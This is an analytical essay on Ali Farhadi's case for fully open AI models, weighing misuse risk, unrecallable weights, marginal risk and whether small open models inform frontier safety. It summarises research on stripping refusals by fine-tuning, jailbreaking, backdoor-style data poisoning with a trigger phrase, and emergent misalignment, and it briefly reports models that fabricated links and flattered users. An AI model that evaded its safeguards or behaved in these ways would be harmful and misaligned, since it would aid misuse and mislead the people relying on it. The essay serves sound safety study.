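# Criticisms of Ali Farhadi's case for fully open AI models, and his replies

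## What Farhadi argued for and what a fully open release contains

Ali Farhadi is a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, from July 2023 to March 2026. While there, he argued that AI developers should publish their training data and code along with their models. Many companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, keep them private and sell access. Others let anyone download the finished model but say little about how they made it. Farhadi gave safety as one of his reasons for full release, which put him at odds with people who think safety is the best reason to keep powerful models private.

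Farhadi specialises in computer vision. He has been at the University of Washington for almost 15 years and is a professor there. He joined Ai2 in 2015 and co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinout that made AI models run on small devices. Apple bought it for an estimated $200 million, in 2019 according to Farhadi and in 2020 according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. He led machine-learning work at Apple until Ai2 hired him back as chief executive. GeekWire reported that he left Ai2 in March 2026 and joined Microsoft. He now heads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time). In an August interview for GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), he said he was still "a big advocate of open source", though Microsoft has not opened its frontier models and seems to have no plan to do so soon.

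Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. It had about 200 staff when Farhadi left. The institute was publishing models in full long before he took over. In 2018 it released the weights, code and test results for ELMo, an early language model trained on large amounts of web text, along with a paper explaining how it was built. Farhadi later told senators that other researchers had built much better models by working on ELMo's limitations. Under him, Ai2 built a family of fully open language models called Olmo (written OLMo until 2025). In *Our new CEO, a Best Paper Award at CVPR* (2023), the Ai2 newsletter announcing his appointment, he said the world needed a place where "data, algorithms, and models" were open to all.

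### The parts of a release

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions become good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour.

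Farhadi described a more unusual method in an October 2023 keynote to founders and investors, transcribed in Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi* (2023). The method was to take a base model, train a toxic version of it, and then move the base model's weights in the opposite direction. He said the result was as accurate as the original and ten times less toxic. The procedure requires only the weights from the developer.

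With the training data, an outsider can investigate where a behaviour came from and check whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. People who have only the weights can be misled about the second. Researchers often download a model and train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to, say, mathematics problems. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, cite work in which spurious rewards, which do not track whether an answer is right, improved scores as much as true ones did. They attribute this to contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data had contained the test. When those data are private, an outsider has no direct way to tell whether a model has learned something or is recalling it.

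Releasing the training code and configuration (the settings of the training run) saves other groups from rediscovering how a model was trained. Farhadi complained in the keynote that anyone who admires a model and wants to build a similar one must run hundreds of expensive experiments to work out what its maker did. His complaint included the energy and water those experiments consume.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can use a series of them to find out roughly when a model gained an ability, or to resume training from an earlier point with a different recipe. The five small models in Ai2's 30 November 2026 release, *Introducing Olmicro*, came with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, in most cases one for every 1,000 training steps.

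Evaluations are the tests and the code that scores them, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. Farhadi also wanted researchers to connect evaluation to training, so that they could steer a model away from toxicity from the start. He said that once a model has absorbed some kinds of information, its makers will have a hard time keeping it from revealing them. Documentation explains how the parts of the release fit together.

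### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep its training data and code private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluations and documentation.

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released on 20 November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, is a fully open release. Ettinger and colleagues, including Farhadi, call everything that went into it the "model flow". For the first and longest stage of training, Ai2 published the mix of about 6 trillion tokens it used and the pool of 9 trillion from which it drew the mix. It did the same for two later stages, one heavy in mathematics and code and the other in long documents. It also released the data for turning the raw model into an assistant,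 the code, the training logs and checkpoints from every stage. An outsider with a great deal of computing power could try to repeat the whole run, and Ai2 supplied a sample of 150 billion tokens for those with less.

Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the same size as Ai2's improved Olmo 3.1 Think. Alibaba released the final weights but not the base model, which is the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. By Ai2's own measurements, Olmo scored 78.1 on the 2025 problems of a US mathematics competition, and Qwen scored 70.9. On a set of hard science questions, Olmo scored 57.5 and Qwen scored 67.3. So full openness did not leave Ai2 far behind at that size, although neither is a frontier model.

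The first OLMo was out by June 2024, when Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) described it as fully open source. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents its successor in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also lists a 1-billion version. An update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025. Olmicro, which came out after Farhadi left, ranges from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Other projects doing this kind of work include Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus.

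Farhadi did not always define open and closed models the same way. In his statement to the Senate, he called openness a spectrum and counted a model as open when its developer releases the training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. That list omits intermediate checkpoints. He counted a model as closed if it comes without information key to understanding how its developer made it. Read strictly, this definition includes any open-weight model whose developer withholds the training data.

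Farhadi was friendlier to open-weight models in a February 2025 interview with the Associated Press. He said that models such as Meta's "are great" but "aren't open source", a term he reserved for models that give access to "every part of the puzzle". He called the closed nature of AI work the biggest threat to innovation in the field. Asked why so few developers share their data, he guessed that some of the data contain questionable material, and added that companies regard data as their real intellectual property.

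Early that same year he had said on a GeekWire podcast that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "a proof point that open source will win". Yet Ettinger and colleagues class the DeepSeek model in their comparison as open-weight only. His loose use of "open source" matters to his case because some of the benefits he credits to openness need only the weights and others need the data.

### The argument from safety

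The fullest version of his case is the statement he wrote for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI policy that Senator Chuck Schumer convened with three colleagues. The statement itself carries no date. Ai2 (2023) placed it at the seventh forum in its December newsletter, and Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, dated that meeting to 29 November 2023. Farhadi observed in it that many people favour closed models because they believe such models are inherently safer. His answer was that "closed and safe are not synonyms". The reasoning behind the line, which he spread over the statement and the keynote of the month before, comes to this:

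1. Making AI systems safe depends on understanding why they behave as they do.
2. To understand a model's behaviour, researchers need its training data and the details of its training as well as its weights.
3. Closed models deny researchers that access.
4. So closing a model does not make it safe.

He made the same point to the New York Times in October 2023, in an interview that Ai2 (2023) quoted in its November newsletter. He said he was pushing for a "glass box", and that once developers open everything, people can discuss a model's behaviour and "explain partly what's happening inside". He was right to say "partly". He also told the senators that explainability was a young field, that nobody yet knew why AI systems make certain decisions, and that it was too early to regulate explainability.

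The contaminated tests support Premise 2. Ai2 added further support in November 2026, after Farhadi had left, when it reported that independent researchers had used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. But his own example of the toxic model counts against the strict form of the premise, because that repair needed no training data. His answer, in the keynote, was that developers still cannot control their models even with such repairs after the fact, and that control requires working on data, model and evaluation together.

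Premise 3 is true of outsiders but not of the company that made the model, because its staff can see and study everything. Farhadi therefore went too far when he told the senators that explainability research cannot make progress on closed models. Outsiders do lose the chance to check the company's findings. A company could allow some checking, without publishing anything, by admitting selected researchers under contract. Farhadi did not discuss this arrangement in the statement.

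His conclusion that a closed model may be unsafe does not show that an open one is safer, and the statement does not compare the two risks. He asked the senators for public spending on computing power, data and evaluation, for incentives and "reasonable protections" for developers who build in the open, and for public education about AI, but he did not ask them to make openness compulsory. The protections partly concerned copyright. Ai2 holds that training on copyrighted text is fair use, but authors can discover their work in the data a developer publishes, and Farhadi said the law as it stood therefore discouraged disclosure.

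He rarely debated named critics point by point. The advocates of closed models in the Senate statement are just "many people", and most of his other remarks on the subject come from talks or from answers to journalists. The critics, for their part, mostly wrote about open release in general and seldom about Ai2. Their objections can still be set against his argument, and for the most part they leave premises 1 and 3 alone. They bear on what he needs in order to get from "closing a model does not make it safe" to "developers should release models in full", which is three further assumptions:

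5. *The good that comes of a full release outweighs the harm people can do with the model.* Critics who worry about misuse deny this. They also resist the conclusion at step 4, since a company that keeps its weights can cut off a dangerous user, and a company that has published them cannot take them back. Farhadi was no friend of haste himself: he said at the Axios event that the industry had broken the public's trust by deploying AI "prematurely at scale". Ai2 also put restrictions on use into the licence it preferred at the time of the statement.
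6. *What researchers learn from models they can open holds for the most capable ones.* Critics who doubt that small open models help with frontier safety attack this assumption, and premise 2 suffers with it. Full access to Olmo 3 may explain Olmo 3 very well and still say little about a far larger system.
7. *Somebody can afford to go on building fully open models that are good enough to be worth studying.* The objection from cost is aimed here, and it came from inside Ai2 as well. When Farhadi stepped down, the chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the cost of open research at the largest scale was "extraordinary".

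## Misuse, and why released weights cannot be recalled

Critics who worry about misuse doubt that the good of a full release outweighs the harm. They argue that a capable model gives some people uplift, meaning a greater chance of doing something harmful than they would have with their other tools. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The altered model then runs on private hardware, where its developer cannot see what people ask it or cut them off.

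The argument's steps about safeguards and monitoring are well supported, and the main dispute is over uplift. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, report that "uncensored" versions of a small Llama 2 model were in public code repositories within two days of Meta's release. They estimate that uncensoring the largest Llama 2 cost $200, compared with $3 million to $6 million to train it. Researchers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing methods. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, are more favourable to open release, and some of them worked for organisations that practise it,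 but they accept that developers cannot easily monitor downloaded models.

### Evidence of uplift

Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon at MIT in 2023. Seventeen people, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, played would-be bioterrorists and tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model. Meta's own version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while a version without the safeguards nearly always tried to help. Nobody completed a plan in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came very close.

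The exercise showed how much the refusals had withheld. It could not show uplift, because no group used only a search engine, and the organisers said that a person with the right skills could work out several routes from published sources. Kapoor and colleagues later examined seven studies of misuse, including this one, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of them. In October 2024, Bommasani told Tech Brew that he had still seen nothing that materially strengthened the evidence of added biological risk.

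*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled laboratory trial in which one group of novices had access to language models, another had only the internet, and both attempted the same virology tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter. The models did seem to help with one step, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with models managed it, compared with 40 of 64 without. The models tested are now well over a year old.

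The evidence from cybersecurity is more recent and concerns real attacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking frameworks, which are programs that let a model work through an attack by itself. Attackers were combining these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that others host, so criminals can use closed models too, and the agency did not say how much attackers relied on each route. It described the attackers as more persistent as well as faster, but said that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good practice would prevent nearly everything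 it had seen.

### What a developer cannot take back

If somebody finds a danger in a hosted model, the company can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once. A developer that has published weights can only take down its own download page. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who already have copies can keep sharing them, whatever the developer wants.

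This matters more because developers cannot find every danger before release. Other people keep building tools around a released model, as the hacking frameworks show, and those tools can make it more useful to an attacker than it was at release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, using DeepSeek's R1 model as an example, that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still talk a model past its refusals, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. CFG, a European think tank, warns that the dangers of open-weight models may become clear only after a major misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release, in which developers open a more capable model only after showing that it is safe enough.

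Farhadi does not appear to have answered the point about recall directly. In his statement to the Senate, he said that closed and safe are not synonyms, but he did not mention recall. The closest he came to a reply was at the Axios summit in June 2024, where he asked the audience to choose between two worlds facing a "hypothetical threat". In one, "only a handful of people can fix it"; in the other, there are "millions of experts who can jump on the call and solve the problem". Ai2 has made the same case, saying that safety problems are too big for any one institute and that it opens everything so that the whole community can work on them.

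Farhadi's comparison holds the threat fixed and varies only the number of people who can respond. It leaves out the critics' objection that release makes the threat more likely. "Fix" is also ambiguous, because repairing the model does not end the threat. Honest users will download the new version, but a misuser will keep the old one. Security updates to open software avoid this problem because they protect the person who installs them. On this point, the handful of people at a closed company have an advantage over the millions, because their repair reaches everyone who uses the service.

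His reply is stronger if the experts repair the systems a misuser would attack. There is good evidence that such repairs are speeding up. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But Horne credited AI in general, and much of that work may have used closed models. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature.

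Defenders also have limited time, since O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay that uses the same range, argues that most of the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors lack the weights. A software maker can patch a flaw within months, but biological defences may take much longer. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the COVID-19 virus crossed the globe in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year. The "millions of experts" reply is therefore somewhat persuasive about hacking but much less so about pandemics.

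### Marginal risk

A stronger defence of Ai2's releases is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models, existing open models and search engines. Kapoor and colleagues developed a procedure for assessing it. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself, and states the assumptions. They applied the procedure in February 2024 and found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a great deal from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

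In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the release − success rate without it)

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 5% of the time with the tools they already have. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| The new model, compared with open models already available | Success rate without it | Success rate with it | Extra successful attacks a year |
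|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Slightly stronger | 5% | 6% | 10 |
| Much stronger | 5% | 15% | 100 |

Releasing a model behind the open frontier (the best models anyone can already download) does not add to the risk of misuse, because a criminal who wants help will use a better one. This argument weakens as the model approaches that frontier and no longer applies once the model passes it. The developer then has to justify the release by its benefits.

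Ai2 relied on a rough version of this reasoning from the start. In *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the first model, the Ai2 engineer Dirk Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledged that people might use the models in harmful ways. They argued that a stricter licence "would not remove the overall risk in the field" because comparable models were already available under very permissive licences. The argument is theirs rather than Farhadi's, though they thanked him for feedback.

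Ai2 has also published results from Ettinger and colleagues, who ran Olmo 3 on WMDP, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They report scores of 34.8 for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, 32.7 for its 3.1 update and 24.0 for Qwen 3 32B. These are almost certainly not percentages of correct answers, because random guessing would get 25% right and Qwen is far better than that. If they are percentages of wrong answers, the two Olmo models got about 65% and 67% right and Qwen got about 76%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four other open models got between 78% and 86% of the biology questions right and between 65% and 77% of the chemistry questions.

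So Olmo probably knows less of this material than models anyone could already download. But a quiz tests knowledge, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a high score on the chemistry part does not by itself show that a model could help make a weapon. No one seems to have tested people attempting a dangerous task with Olmo's help.

One of the formula's two weak points is that it holds the number of attempts constant, although a cheap model may raise it. In the invented example, if attempts doubled to 2,000 and the success rate stayed at 5%, there would be 50 more successful attacks a year, and the formula would show none of them. The NCSC described something close to this, in which the weaknesses are old but attacks cost less to run. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues' finding that automated searches for flaws posed a low risk holds up poorly now, though they warned that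 the answer would change as models improved.

The other difficulty is that the baseline moves. The Beam report calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", but once Beam can be downloaded, it becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the success rate by half a percentage point. Each adds five successful attacks a year in the example, which its developer may fairly call small. Together they double the total from 50 to 100, and none of the earlier releases can be withdrawn when the total becomes alarming. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after concluding that they were no more dangerous than existing ones, a test that CFG criticizes as "a moving target".

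Olmo has so far avoided this problem because it is much weaker than its rivals. But Farhadi's argument was about how developers in general should release models, and marginal risk does not support his case for the most capable ones. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

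### From ImpACT to Apache 2.0

Ai2 at first tried to restrain misuse by contract. In August 2023 it presented its ImpACT licences as a step institutions could take while waiting for regulation. It sorted data and models by risk instead of by type. Anyone could use and modify what Ai2 released, subject to a list of forbidden uses. Users could pass on low-risk material if they bound the next user to the same restrictions. They could share what they made from medium-risk material, but not the material itself. They could share neither high-risk material nor anything they made from it. Ai2 put Dolma, the three trillion tokens of text it had collected to train OLMo, in the medium class. Farhadi told the senators that Ai2 used this licence "when possible".

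Less than five months after the Senate forum, Ai2 stopped using the earlier licence for Dolma. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024), dated 15 April, announced a move to ODC-BY, a data licence that lets people copy, alter and redistribute the data if they credit the source. Researchers had found uses for Dolma that Ai2 had not expected, such as guessing what closed models had trained on, and they wanted more flexible terms. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 released the OLMo 1.7 model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses.

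The change probably did little harm to safety. ImpACT gave a violator 30 days to fix the violation, after which Ai2 could end the licence and publicly name the violator. That might deter a company with a reputation to protect but not a criminal, and Ai2 could not monitor how people used their copies. Still, the licence was the only safeguard against misuse that Farhadi mentioned when he described Ai2's releases to the senators, and nothing comparable replaced it.

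### Data, checkpoints and filtering

A fully open release gives a misuser more than the weights, though most of the extra material seems to add little danger. Early checkpoints are saved before a model has learned to refuse anything. On a test designed to draw out toxic text, Groeneveld and colleagues found that the raw OLMo produced it 81.4% of the time and the finished assistant 1.7%. But someone who can remove refusals for a few hundred dollars saves little by starting from the raw model. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that was already available. The code and training recipe could help a careless group build a stronger model, if it can pay for the computing.

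Filtering the training data can also build in a safeguard that survives release. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous biology out of a model from the start. They listed terms that suggest the subject and searched the training text for documents containing at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens and attacked them by fine-tuning on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood, and lost none of their unrelated abilities on the team's tests.

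The result fits Farhadi's keynote warning about information a model has already absorbed. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood this attack when it was combined with fine-tuning. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. The models were weak, and the team stopped training them once they passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the method may not work equally well on frontier models.

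A developer can filter its training data without publishing it, so the safeguard does not depend on full openness, but outsiders need some disclosure to check it. O'Brien and colleagues complain that several frontier developers mention filtering but none gives precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Full release would answer that complaint, but publishing everything a filter caught could also make the filtering easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to undoing their filter is getting good training material on the forbidden subject, and creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. They released their models and filtering code but, out of caution, withheld their dataset of filtered text. If Ai2 did the same with Olmo, it would have to make an exception to its own definition of an open model.

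## Whether small open models help make frontier systems safe

The largest Olmo has 32 billion weights, partly because Ai2 cannot afford to train much bigger models. A finding from a model of that size or smaller helps with frontier safety only if the model shows the behaviour in question and the result holds as models grow.

Nobody seems to have challenged Farhadi directly on whether small open models help make frontier systems safe, and he does not appear to have addressed the question. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this doubt about one method of making models behave well. They complain that most reproducible work uses relatively small models, which makes it hard to know how the method's effects change with model size.

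Whether work on small models applies to frontier systems depends on what researchers build or learn. A tool developed with a small model, such as a filter that spots harmful requests, may work just as well with a large one. Findings about how training data shape behaviour may also apply to larger models, but researchers have to check them at several sizes. They can't use a small model to study a behaviour that appears only in very capable ones.

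Farhadi's closest reply concerns access. In his October keynote, *The State of Open-Source Models & Importance of an Open AI Ecosystem*, Farhadi (2023) described two ways to deal with a toxic model. Developers can "put a bandage on it and scold every time it is toxic", but then somebody will jailbreak it (get round its safeguards with a clever prompt). Or they can make the model unlearn the behaviour. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) likewise says that fixes to closed models "tend to act like band-aids" because each one patches a single narrow behaviour. Ai2's principles were to treat safety as a technical problem at every stage from data to evaluation, to work on it in the open, to keep revising it, and to cover many languages and cultures. These arguments may be right about what researchers need to understand a model, but they don't establish whether findings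 from a model with 7 billion weights apply to one with several hundred billion.

### Subtracting a toxic model

The keynote's example of unlearning makes a good test, because the paper behind it covers more than one size. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a team that included Farhadi, worked with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments until more than half of what it wrote was toxic. They then moved the original's weights in the opposite direction:

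new weights = original − λ × (toxic version − original)

The number λ (lambda) sets how far to move. Here are three invented weights, with λ = 0.5:

| Original | Toxic version | Difference | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The edit lowers the top weight, which toxic training raised, and raises the middle weight, which toxic training lowered. The last weight stays the same because toxic training didn't change it. If λ is too large, the model stops writing sensible text, so the team tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that left the model almost as good as before at predicting ordinary prose. They then had each model write 1,000 passages and counted the toxic ones.

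| GPT-2 model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million weights) | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.5 times |
| Medium (355 million) | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 times |
| Large (774 million) | 4.8% | 0.8% | 6 times |

The best result for text was a sixfold reduction in toxicity, in a model with fewer than a billion weights. Farhadi told his audience that a model became "10x less toxic" and did not name it. But the trend supports him, since the edit worked better in larger versions of GPT-2, and the team saw the same pattern in image models.

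Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, tried plain subtraction on a Llama 2 model about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large. The toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another. The model's average on general tasks also dropped, from 35.9 to 31.5. These tests differ from the GPT-2 ones, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results are still worse than the GPT-2 trend suggested. Ilharco and colleagues had warned that subtraction works less well on behaviour a model already shows strongly, which may be part of the reason.

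Damirchi and colleagues blamed overlap between the toxic direction and what the model needed for other work. They compared the direction with those from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, removed what was shared, and subtracted only the rest. The two toxicity scores fell to 5.9 and 32.1, and the model kept most of its general ability. The method therefore carried over to a larger model, but only after this correction.

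The repair required the model's weights but not its training data. Training data are useful for finding out why unlearning fails. According to Ai2, researchers at Saarland University and the Mila institute used Olmo 7B and its training text to show that facts that appear more often in the data are harder to erase. They could not have counted those appearances if the developer had withheld the data.

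### What came out of Ai2's releases

The safety tools Ai2 described in 2024 are the easiest results to apply to a frontier model. WildTeaming finds the tricks people use to get round safeguards and reproduces those tricks automatically. Ai2 reported that WildTeaming found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems, and used it to build a set of 262,000 training examples. WildGuard is a small moderation tool that judges whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the model refused. Its dataset has 92,000 labelled examples across 13 categories of risk.

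Both work on a model's input and output text, so a company could use either with a closed model. That also means a developer can publish a filter while keeping its model private, so they do little to support the case for full openness. A filter around a model is also something of a band-aid by Ai2's own standard.

The research that Ai2 cites in its July 2026 post, *Who gets to understand AI?*, relies much more on training data. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses of Olmo, and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can exaggerate how much models have improved. A third group, from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center, searched Olmo's training text to study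 how models reason about drug names.

Ai2 wrote that a fully open model was "essential" in all these cases, which is clearly true for work that searches the training text. The finding about paraphrased questions probably matters most for frontier safety, because questions from a safety test can leak into training data in the same way. The medical studies are useful but only loosely related to the dangers people fear in frontier models.

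A better example comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It examined preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on Ai2's preference dataset for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs, made models more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests framed as fiction. The company traced the loss of safety to pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. Once it addressed those pairs, it kept the gains without that loss.

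Goodfire could forecast such changes before training, and its forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models later learned. The forecasts also revealed a change nobody would have tested for, a new preference for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The models still invented some web links on sensitive topics and flattered people who sent them nonsense about physics.

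This is close to what Farhadi had asked for in the keynote, with evaluation, data and model working together. Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire as saying that because the team could reproduce Olmo's whole pipeline, "we didn't have to guess" which part had caused an effect. Goodfire repeated the work on Llama models of up to 70 billion weights, using an older Ai2 dataset for the largest, and found the same weakening of safeguards. Because the dataset changed, this isn't a clean test of size. But it shows that open data can be useful beyond the models Ai2 can afford, since anyone can train a larger open-weight model on that data.

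Olmicro lets researchers study the effect of model size alone, because its five models share one architecture and training recipe. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors. Ai2 fitted a line to the average test scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest one's score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points.

That is encouraging, but the prediction covers less than a doubling in size, from 1.4 billion weights to 2.7 billion. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, is about 250 times as large as the biggest Olmicro. The scores measure skills such as reading, mathematics and coding, and their average can change smoothly even when a behaviour appears suddenly.

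### Experiments across sizes

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, is the clearest case of an effect that held as models grew. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. They found that 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

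By training models of several sizes, the team learned that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Poisoning 0.0035% of the data was enough for the smallest model, and the 13-billion-weight model needed less than a twentieth of that share. A researcher with only the smallest model might have expected both to need the same percentage. The team tested a different attack on Pythia, an older fully open suite, because its code and checkpoints let them resume training from halfway. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, so people at a frontier company have found small open models useful for safety research. It is still not known whether 250 documents would poison a frontier model, but the possibility is worrying.

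Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, grows with model size. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights on code with security holes. They ran the experiment twice. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others, the smallest with 30 billion, showed it once. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67. When they fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation rose to 0.90.

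A group limited to models of Olmo's size could easily have missed the effect with insecure code and concluded there was nothing to worry about. If it had used medical advice, it would have found the effect but underestimated it. So whether researchers find a behaviour in a small model depends partly on how they try to bring it out, and failing to find it there is poor evidence that a larger model is safe.

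Small models can still show how such a behaviour works. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used models of 7 billion to 14 billion weights, including Olmo 3 7B. They gave the models harmful examples of four tasks, such as advising and summarising, in three subject areas. The misbehaviour spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A developer could use this to decide where to look for misbehaviour after fine-tuning, but someone would first have to check that the pattern holds in models above 200 billion weights.

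Baines and colleagues found an effect of alignment midtraining that was missing at the smallest model size. In alignment midtraining, a developer continues a model's early training on documents about how an AI should behave, before teaching it to act as an assistant. The team trained some models on documents about invented shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, mixing in Ai2's open data. They then fine-tuned the models on cases where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

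The documents made no difference to the model with 4 billion weights at any dose tried, up to 50 million tokens. They did affect models with 12 billion, 27 billion and about 110 billion weights, and the largest chose according to the charter 90% of the time. Someone with only the smallest model would have rejected the method. But the method was fragile at all three larger sizes. When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit, the largest model chose according to the charter only 13% of the time.

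In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the benefit without removing it. Both this study and O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering out dangerous biology used only one model size, so neither provides a trend to extrapolate to larger models.

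Baines and colleagues say that their methods are based on public knowledge and may well differ from those of frontier companies, and that more openness from those companies would help settle the matter. This supports Farhadi's complaint about secrecy. But the researchers lack information about how frontier models are made, and another small open model would not provide it.

### What people have learned about closed models

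The history of emergent misalignment counts against Farhadi's claim to the senators that explainability research cannot make progress on closed models. As Schreiber and Goldstein recount, researchers first demonstrated it in 2025 in GPT-4o, a closed model. The researchers compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and only the insecure version became misaligned. The comparison identified a cause of the misalignment, which is at least part of an explanation.

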